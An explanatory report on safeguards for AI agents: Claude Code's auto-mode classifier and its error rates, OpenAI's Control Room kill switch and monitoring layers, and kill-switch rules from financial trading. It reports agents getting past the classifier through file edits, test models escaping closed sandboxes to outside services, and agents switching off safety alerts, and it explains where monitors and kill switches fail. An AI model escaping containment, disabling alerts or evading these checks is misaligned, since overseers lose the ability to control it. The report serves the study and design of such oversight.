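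In an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask. Under the March design, Claude Code ended the process. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so the breaker no longer stops the run. An agent could keep proposing variants of a harmful action until the classifier missed one. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through (the first published miss rate), the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier will often block a variant for the same reason as before. Still, ending the run seems safer when the agent can reach anything valuable. A company could arrange this itself, because Claude Code can run the company's own program after each denial, and that program could count the denials.

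Auto mode generally fails closed. If Anthropic's server reviews a session but returns no verdict on a call, Claude Code denies the call, and it can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. Some sessions with telemetry switched off used to fall back on a built-in classifier when the server couldn't check a call. Since 6 November, Claude Code has instead asked the user or denied the call, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026).

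Some failed reviews don't count towards the breaker, which makes sense because a failed review isn't evidence that the action was risky. Failed reviews can outnumber usable ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small open model had to review 160 requests and explain its decisions in a set format. In each of three runs, between 117 and 124 answers were unusable, and every unusable answer blocked the request. A company that counted only blocks would have thought this guard was strict, when most of its reviews had produced no usable decision.

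Neither a denial nor a tripped breaker undoes what the agent has already done. If the company kept its ledger as a file in the project folder, the bill-paying agent could mark the invoice as paid without a review, and the entry would remain after the classifier blocked the payment. Auto mode decides whether to allow a command before it starts, so stopping one that is already running requires a separate control, such as OpenAI's Control Room.

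### The first error rates

Anthropic published its first measurements with the March article, using three sets of actions. The harmless calls came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The 52 harmful actions were real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third set contained artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Real harmful actions let through, out of 52 | Artificial data leaks let through, out of 1,000 |
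|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can cancel blocks but not add them. It therefore can't raise the false-positive rate, but it lets a harmful action through whenever it wrongly cancels a block. It removed about 95% of the false positives, while the false-negative rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

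A second reviewer has the opposite effect if both reviewers must approve. In a test by Jing and colleagues on 1,215 permission requests with known correct answers, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model's approval removed that error, but the second model vetoed 171 requests that the rules allowed.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about 9. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind for a classifier to detect.

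In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### What 0.4% means in practice

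Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 200 harmless calls is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Real errors probably cluster. If the classifier doesn't recognize a server as the company's, it may block every call to that server and nothing else. The average would still be 0.8 false positives per 200 calls, but fewer sessions would have any. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, though its sessions may also have been shorter.

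Clustering also explains how harmless work can trip the breaker. If errors were independent, three false positives in a row would occur in only about one session in 80,000. When the breaker trips, either the agent keeps trying something risky or the classifier keeps making the same mistake, and asking a person is a reasonable response to both.

The second calculation concerns how many blocks are correct. Nobody has published the share of calls that are harmful, so assume it is one in 1,000. Out of 100,000 calls, this gives:

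| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocks are correct, or about 17%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the false-negative rate.)

The fast filter alone would produce about 8,500 false positives, and only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. The second stage removes roughly 8,100 of those false positives but lets through about 10 more harmful calls. By the rule used for DreamGuard, adding the second stage is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless stop.

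The two-stage design seems right for everyday coding. The stricter filter would wrongly block about 17 calls in a session of 200, close to the limit of 20 that brings back manual approval. Many users would probably turn the checks off and lose the protection of both stages. If a needless stop leads to only one retry, losing a production database would be far worse, which seems to favour the stricter filter. But for a production database, adding a deny rule makes more sense than relying on the classifier.

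### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls if one in 1,000 were harmful. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual requests. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks bypassed, so for many users the alternative to auto mode wasn't careful review.

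Anthropic examined the problem in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

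| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed level. Human review of the commands auto mode allowed would have added little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

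The result is strong evidence that routine clicking is a poor safeguard, but it probably exaggerates the difference. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. A developer who sees a command aimed at a real customer database may well pay more attention. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that reads text, and the study didn't measure how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would each have stopped. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, accepts that auto mode beats constant prompting but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

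Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

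In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, even with permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

### AmPermBench: the right action on the wrong target

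In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much worse figure. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request makes the user's general aim clear, but the exact target, scope or risk level may not be. For example, a user might write "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. A fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised.

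The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode let through 115 of them, a false-negative rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or about 20%. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the classifier made little difference to the rate of safe completion.

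Nearly half of the misses never reached the classifier. The test used simulated tools, and when the agent couldn't find the expected command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. Ji and colleagues consider this gap their most important finding.

The simulation probably makes the gap look larger than it usually is. In the test, removing an entry from a file called `objects.json` counts as deleting the stored object. In most companies, editing a local file wouldn't affect cloud storage until another program applied the change, and the classifier might review that later step. The gap is real for companies that run their systems from such files, particularly if a program applies every change automatically.

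Excluding file edits gives a fairer measure of the classifier, but it still performed poorly. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). It did worst when the request named a single target, apparently because cancelling one job looks more routine than cancelling four. In tasks involving production systems, the false-positive rate was 35%, compared with 9% elsewhere, while the false-negative rate was only modestly lower, at 75% compared with 88%.

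The table compares these figures with the others.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions tested | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first test | 52 real actions that someone had refused or flagged | 17% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 actions on unauthorised targets | 81% |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | 91 actions on unauthorised targets | 70% |
| Tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

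Ji and colleagues say that their figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The two tests require different judgements from the classifier. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever owns the disk, so the command's text is often enough to justify a block. Whether cancelling a job is harmful depends on whose job it is, which the classifier usually can't determine because it doesn't receive the tools' results. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that its misses occur when the classifier recognises the danger but misjudges whether the action was permitted.

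AmPermBench is limited because the researchers ran each request only once and used another language model to judge the actions. That model agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 actions. The 81% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary coding, where most commands have an obvious target, but it is more relevant to someone who plans to let an agent clean up shared systems after a vague request.

### Changes since the first tests

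Since the test in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about its surroundings. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether a code upload's destination is public or private. An approval must name what makes an action dangerous, such as the branch in a force-push. These changes address the problem AmPermBench exposed, but none would identify the owner of a computing job.

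Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

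Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and later versions extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

If a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code in the terminal asks the user and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This rule is a small circuit breaker that fails closed, unlike the main denial counter in an unattended run.

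### Commands that hide their effects

A classifier that reads the text of a command can also miss harm in the code that the command runs. Willison gives the example of a project with instructions for the agent to fetch files using a named package before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the package could send private data to an attacker.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Shall We Approve?*. They hid file deletion or overwriting inside the tools for 102 harmless-looking tasks, and paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with an open model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results reflect the design more than Anthropic's own models. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval step. Auto mode wrongly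 blocked 3.9% of the safe versions.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. The command looked as routine as the one that wiped Lemkin's database, and auto mode allowed it.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first and records what it changes. Another model compares those changes with the user's request. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. In the migration task, Caper blocked the command because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

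When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, down from 62.7%. On a broader set of 682 tasks built by other researchers, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The smaller improvement is probably a better guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues designed the first set around hidden file changes, which Caper records.

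Caper can undo a blocked command because the command runs on a copy with no network access. That works for a local database and would probably be worth the few seconds of delay. For the $4,800 payment, Caper could only block and record the attempt to contact the bank.

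## OpenAI's Control Room: cutting off a running job

Auto mode decides on one action at a time and can't stop a command that is already running. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that cuts off a whole job partway through. It covers the research infrastructure where OpenAI trains and tests models and uses them to process data. The models there often use tools, as agents do. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It doesn't undo what the job has already done.

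### A permission check before each output

The system connects three pieces of software. The job's code, which researchers write, runs the experiment. An inference engine runs a model on GPUs and generates its output. The Control Room service records which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The job's code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and receives a job ID.
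2. Whenever the code needs output from a model, it sends a request and the ID to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run. If it may, the model generates a response.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends a stop order to Control Room, which marks that ID as stopped.
5. At the engine's next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

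One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Switching off an engine would interrupt unrelated work and might leave the rest of the dangerous job running on other engines. OpenAI can instead use the job's ID to refuse its requests on every engine.

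An agent needs model output to choose its next tool call, so stopping the job cuts it off from all its tools at once, including unguarded ones. Atomix, by contrast, needs an adapter for each tool. However, a training job may have a model practising many tasks in parallel, and stopping the job ends all of them even if only one went wrong.

### Why the block isn't in the job's code

OpenAI doesn't rely on researchers to build a stop command into each job. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the company considers job code the wrong place for a critical protection because many different people write it and it changes often. A researcher might forget the command, or a bug might break it. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit has this weakness, since a tool has to notice a cancellation and exit by itself.

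Research jobs at OpenAI reach their models through a small number of fairly uniform code paths. A check on those paths covers every job, and even a job with broken code can't get model output without passing it.

An engine that skipped the check would defeat the system. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for engines started without Control Room or with the connection switched off, whether by accident or on purpose. Some of these searches are fixed programs and others use agents. Since the job's own code requests the job ID, a stop will also hold only if that code can't register again and get a new one.

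### The price of cached permissions

The 35 seconds is a maximum, measured from the moment Control Room receives the stop order. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a caching layer stores permissions so that the system can handle the volume of requests. An engine can therefore reuse a recent permission without checking again. If someone stops the job just after the engine has received permission, the engine keeps serving the job until that permission expires.

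A job that makes 50 requests a second could receive up to 50 × 35 = 1,750 more outputs after the stop order. If the whole delay comes from waiting for a single cached permission to expire, and the order is equally likely to arrive at any point before it does, the average would be half that, or 875.

In return, Control Room handles far fewer checks. Without a cache, this job would generate 50 checks a second. With permissions that last 35 seconds, each engine would check once every 1,750 requests at that rate. Shortening permissions to 5 seconds would limit the extra outputs to 250 but require seven times as many checks.

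OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. It could, for instance, have Control Room notify the engines as soon as a job is stopped. Notifications can get lost, though, so permissions would still need to expire as a backup.

ShiftGuard's tests included a guard that checked permission against a cached copy, and under forced races it did no better than having no permission check. Such races may be rare in ordinary use, but stopping a busy job almost guarantees one, because a permission is nearly always live when the stop order arrives. How much this matters depends on the job. Another 1,750 practice answers to mathematics problems would do no harm, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a production volume with a single request.

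### What keeps running after a stop

Control Room stops only the model's output. ETV Bharat explains that the job's code keeps running and can go on sending requests, which the engines refuse. Tool calls that the code has already sent still go ahead. A script that the model wrote and started earlier may also continue, because it needs no further output from the model. Stopping all of this requires shutting down the job's processes and revoking its credentials.

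If the bill-paying agent ran under a similar system, a stop could leave the ledger wrong or the transfer order still with the bank. The agent couldn't repair either problem, because the stop would cut off the model output it needs to work out what to do. Any compensation would have to come from ordinary software that keeps its own record of the completed steps, like the program that runs a saga.

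The surrounding code can also mishandle a refusal. It might retry thousands of times, or treat the missing output as an empty answer and overwrite good data with it. A developer should make the code treat a refusal as a signal to save its state and exit, though the block works without this.

### Failing closed

If the Control Room service goes down, whether because of a bug or because someone deliberately disabled it, the engines refuse every request until it is back. Otherwise, someone could keep a dangerous job going by taking down the service. Diario TI reports that this fail-closed operation already covered all research jobs with frontier models (the most capable ones) when OpenAI made its announcement on 9 November, and that the other research jobs were due to follow within days.

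The drawback is that an outage stops harmless jobs too. If the service were available 99.9% of the time, the engines would refuse all research requests for almost nine hours a year, with a false-positive rate of 100% during those hours. Cached permissions would presumably keep jobs running through an interruption of a few seconds, which is a small benefit of the delay.

A central system can fail for ordinary reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to monitor the health of its computing clusters, which overloaded the software that manages them. ChatGPT and other products were unavailable or degraded for more than four hours, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. The outage shows how an addition meant to improve reliability can take down everything that depends on one central component, although it wasn't a fail-closed shutdown.

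Research can probably tolerate such outages better than a business can. A training run can usually restart from a saved copy, whereas a payment agent that loses its model between two steps may leave its work half finished. OpenAI has so far deployed Control Room only for research. Raj reports that the systems serving outside customers are more centralised and that OpenAI can already take down a model on them. Diario TI notes that the company hasn't said how long this takes.

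### From a warning to a stop order

Control Room cuts off a running job only when it receives a stop order, and it doesn't detect danger itself. Most of OpenAI's work on deciding when to send a stop order came earlier in 2026.

In July, the company described an employee trial of a model built for long tasks. Earlier models tended to stop when they ran into a restriction, according to OpenAI, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a weakness to exploit. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the whole session, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Reviewing the whole session helps with harm that builds up over many steps, as it does in Cordon and DreamGuard. The weak point is probably the user, who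 wants the task finished; testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

The same month, OpenAI models under test got out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

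OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and expensive automated investigators, which look at the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

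Under this rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a job, whereas an ordinary threshold requires strong enough evidence of harm. That seems right for a possible breakout, since the team can resume a job it paused by mistake but may be unable to reverse an intrusion into another company's systems.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, so a job with $100,000 of inference would need about $20,000 of monitoring even if nothing went wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure relates to OpenAI's internal research and that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring.

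### The September run

A month later, another agent in training reached an outside service from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying this led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert fell under the August rule, that was about five times as long as the rule allows for review.

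The table converts each of these delays into outputs, using the same imaginary job that makes 50 requests a second.

| Period | Length | Outputs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| August target, from detecting a concern to issuing an alert | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 90,000 |
| August rule, from paging the teams to pausing the job | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 90,000 |
| September run, before the alert | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 45,000 |
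| September run, from the alert to the manual stop | About 2.5 hours | About 450,000 |
| Control Room, from the stop order to the last output | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 1,750 |

If every step took as long as OpenAI's targets allow, the cached permissions would account for about 1% of the outputs after detection. Eliminating the 35 seconds is worthwhile, but shortening the review would help much more.

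Control Room would have solved only part of the problem in September. It provides a dependable way to stop a job, automatically or manually, but it can't resolve a disagreement about whether to stop. Diario TI notes that OpenAI cites the September run as an example of its monitor working, but doesn't explicitly present Control Room as a response to that run.

A monitoring program can also send the stop order itself, without waiting for a person, if the problem looks serious enough. This produces more false positives, but for jobs that can resume, it makes sense to pause first and review afterwards. Suppose half an hour of idle time costs $2,000, and half an hour of real misbehaviour would cost $1 million. By the cost rule used for DreamGuard, an immediate pause is cheaper once the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.2%. This assumes that the job's code can wait and then continue,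 which is another reason to write it to handle refusals.

### Finding the problem in the first place

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes the first layer, the classifiers that read internal activity, to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.

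The design resembles auto mode's fast filter and slower review, but OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer has cleared to the next layer. This lets it discover what the classifiers miss. The sample is better at revealing patterns than at catching single events, because a behaviour that always got past the classifiers would have to occur 14 times before the sample had an even chance of including it.

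Frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the second model. It reviews the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Unlike auto mode's verdicts, a review at the end of a turn comes after that turn's tool calls, so even an instant stop could not prevent them.

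The monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Fail-closed operation wouldn't help in such a case, because Control Room would still be working normally and would keep granting permission until it received a stop order. One remedy would be to grant a job permission only if there is a recent signal that its monitor is working. Harmless jobs would then also stop whenever that signal was lost.

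In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described counting the monitor's flags over the course of training and using the trend to help decide whether a run should continue or change. The team can act on a rising count even if no single flag crosses a threshold.

We don't know how often these systems stop harmless work. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI hasn't published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many false alerts led to a stop, so outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI uses the switch, even though they can judge how quickly it works.

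### Kill switches for other companies' agents

Most companies that run agents don't own the engines behind them, so they can't install a check there. The Indian Express lists Microsoft, Nvidia and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which dates from November 2026, cuts off an agent's access to models at a gateway, a server that relays requests between the two.

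A gateway works on the same principle as Control Room, but it can block only the requests that pass through it. An agent with a second route to a model, such as a key for another provider or a small model on the same machine, could keep running. OpenAI can search its own clusters for engines that skip the check, but a company would have to search every machine and account its agents can use. Cutting off the model also leaves the agent's other credentials valid. At PocketOS, the token used to delete the volume would still have worked for any script that had it.

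The main objection to all these products is that knowing when to stop an agent is harder than stopping it. The September run supports this, but part of the delay in that run came from an automatic stop that failed, so the switch matters too. A company that buys a kill switch still has to decide which alerts should trigger it, who may use it overnight, and whether that person may act before being sure that the agent should be stopped.

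## Halts required by law: trading rules and AI rules

Companies that run AI agents can mostly decide for themselves what should stop one, but since 2011 US brokers have had to put automatic limits on the orders they send to market. US stock exchanges have paused trading at published price thresholds since the late 1980s. Like AI agents, trading programs act on outside systems faster than people can follow, and a broker can rarely take back a completed trade. These safeguards have sometimes failed. One firm's limits weren't connected to anything, and one country set its threshold so badly that it dropped the scheme within a week.

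### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

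The program was a router that split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

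In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on/off flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded these fills, but the information never reached the router.

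The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

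Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up, but the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to diagnose the fault when they needed to stop the orders first.

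### The limits that didn't stop anything

Knight had limits, including one that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. That limit didn't restrict how many orders the router sent, and it didn't apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 orders.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on total positions in the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but no software blocked orders when the account went over it. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It didn't show the limits, so the staff watching it had to remember them. It raised no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave wrong figures.

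Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. If they had grown steadily at that rate, a connected limit of $2 million would have tripped within the first second. A limit that low might also have stopped a lot of ordinary business, because the account held positions from several sources, but even a $100 million limit would have tripped after about 40 seconds.

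The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders entering its router with the orders leaving it. This check needs no dollar figure, because a router that has received 212 orders and is sending out millions is clearly broken, whatever the orders are worth. A similar check for the bill-paying agent would compare the number of payments with the number of invoices.

Stopping the router couldn't reverse the trades. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to sell off its remaining positions. Other investors had also traded at the distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

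### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires a broker to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent certain orders from entering the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with a price or size outside set bounds, judged one at a time or over a short period;
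- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker sets its own limits, but the SEC requires that they be able to block an order. The SEC faulted Knight because its capital limits were not linked to the software that sent orders and because the firm had no adequate check immediately before orders left the router. Knight had earlier checks, but the router created the bad orders after them. OpenAI's advice to put a guard next to the tool that carries out the action follows the same reasoning.

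The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive to certify every year that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting mistake in the certificate. The staff who reviewed the controls had mostly confirmed that the existing ones worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

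Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The settlement was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given every other broker a strong reason to connect its limits.

RTS 6, the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, has applied since 2018. Article 12 requires an investment firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. An unexecuted order is one that has reached the venue but hasn't yet been matched with a buyer or seller. In the terms used for agents, the kill function cancels staged effects but doesn't affect completed trades.

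Knight would have gained little from this function alone. Its router was turning orders into millions of trades, and cancelling the orders still waiting wouldn't have stopped it from sending more. Article 15 of RTS 6 addresses that problem by requiring limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. An ordinary circuit breaker would wait, then test the strategy with a trial order. The EU rule leaves the decision to restart to a person, which seems right when every trial uses real money.

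RTS 6 also requires a firm's monitoring to raise an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no specific deadline. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who can. A named person with that authority might have ended OpenAI's September run sooner.

### Thresholds that stopped the wrong thing

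The limits in Rule 15c3-5 apply to one firm at a time. Exchanges also halt trading for everyone when price moves exceed public thresholds. Two episodes show how these halts can go wrong.

In the US, each stock and exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock) has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For the most heavily traded securities, the band is normally 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes. In 2015, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

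On 24 August 2015, US shares opened far below their previous close after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 securities, most of which were funds. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 5% at its worst, but one large fund that holds the same shares fell by about a quarter.

The pauses contributed to this gap. Professional traders usually keep a fund's price near the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the holdings hadn't opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, and many pulled back from trading. The fund's price then dropped, which triggered a pause in the fund itself. Some funds were paused again as their prices recovered, which only delayed the correction. Each threshold applied to one security's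 price alone, even though that price depended on other securities.

The exchanges and the SEC kept the bands but changed how they worked. If a security opens without an opening trade, the band now starts from the previous day's closing price. It used to start from the midpoint of the first quotes, which could be far from any sensible price in a panic. The exchanges also agreed on common rules for reopening, so that a pause continues while buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. From 2020 they stopped doubling the width of the bands at the open, but none of the changes altered the percentage used for the ordinary band.

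China's stock market circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed it for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

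The US market-wide breaker has thresholds at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, so after the first halt the market has to fall another 6 percentage points to trigger the second. China's thresholds were only 2 points apart, in a more volatile market. After the first halt there, investors who wanted to sell had good reason to think they might have only minutes left to do it.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

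The Chinese regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. When the market is close to a threshold, investors who have to sell that day sell immediately, because a halt could lock them in. Their selling pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely.

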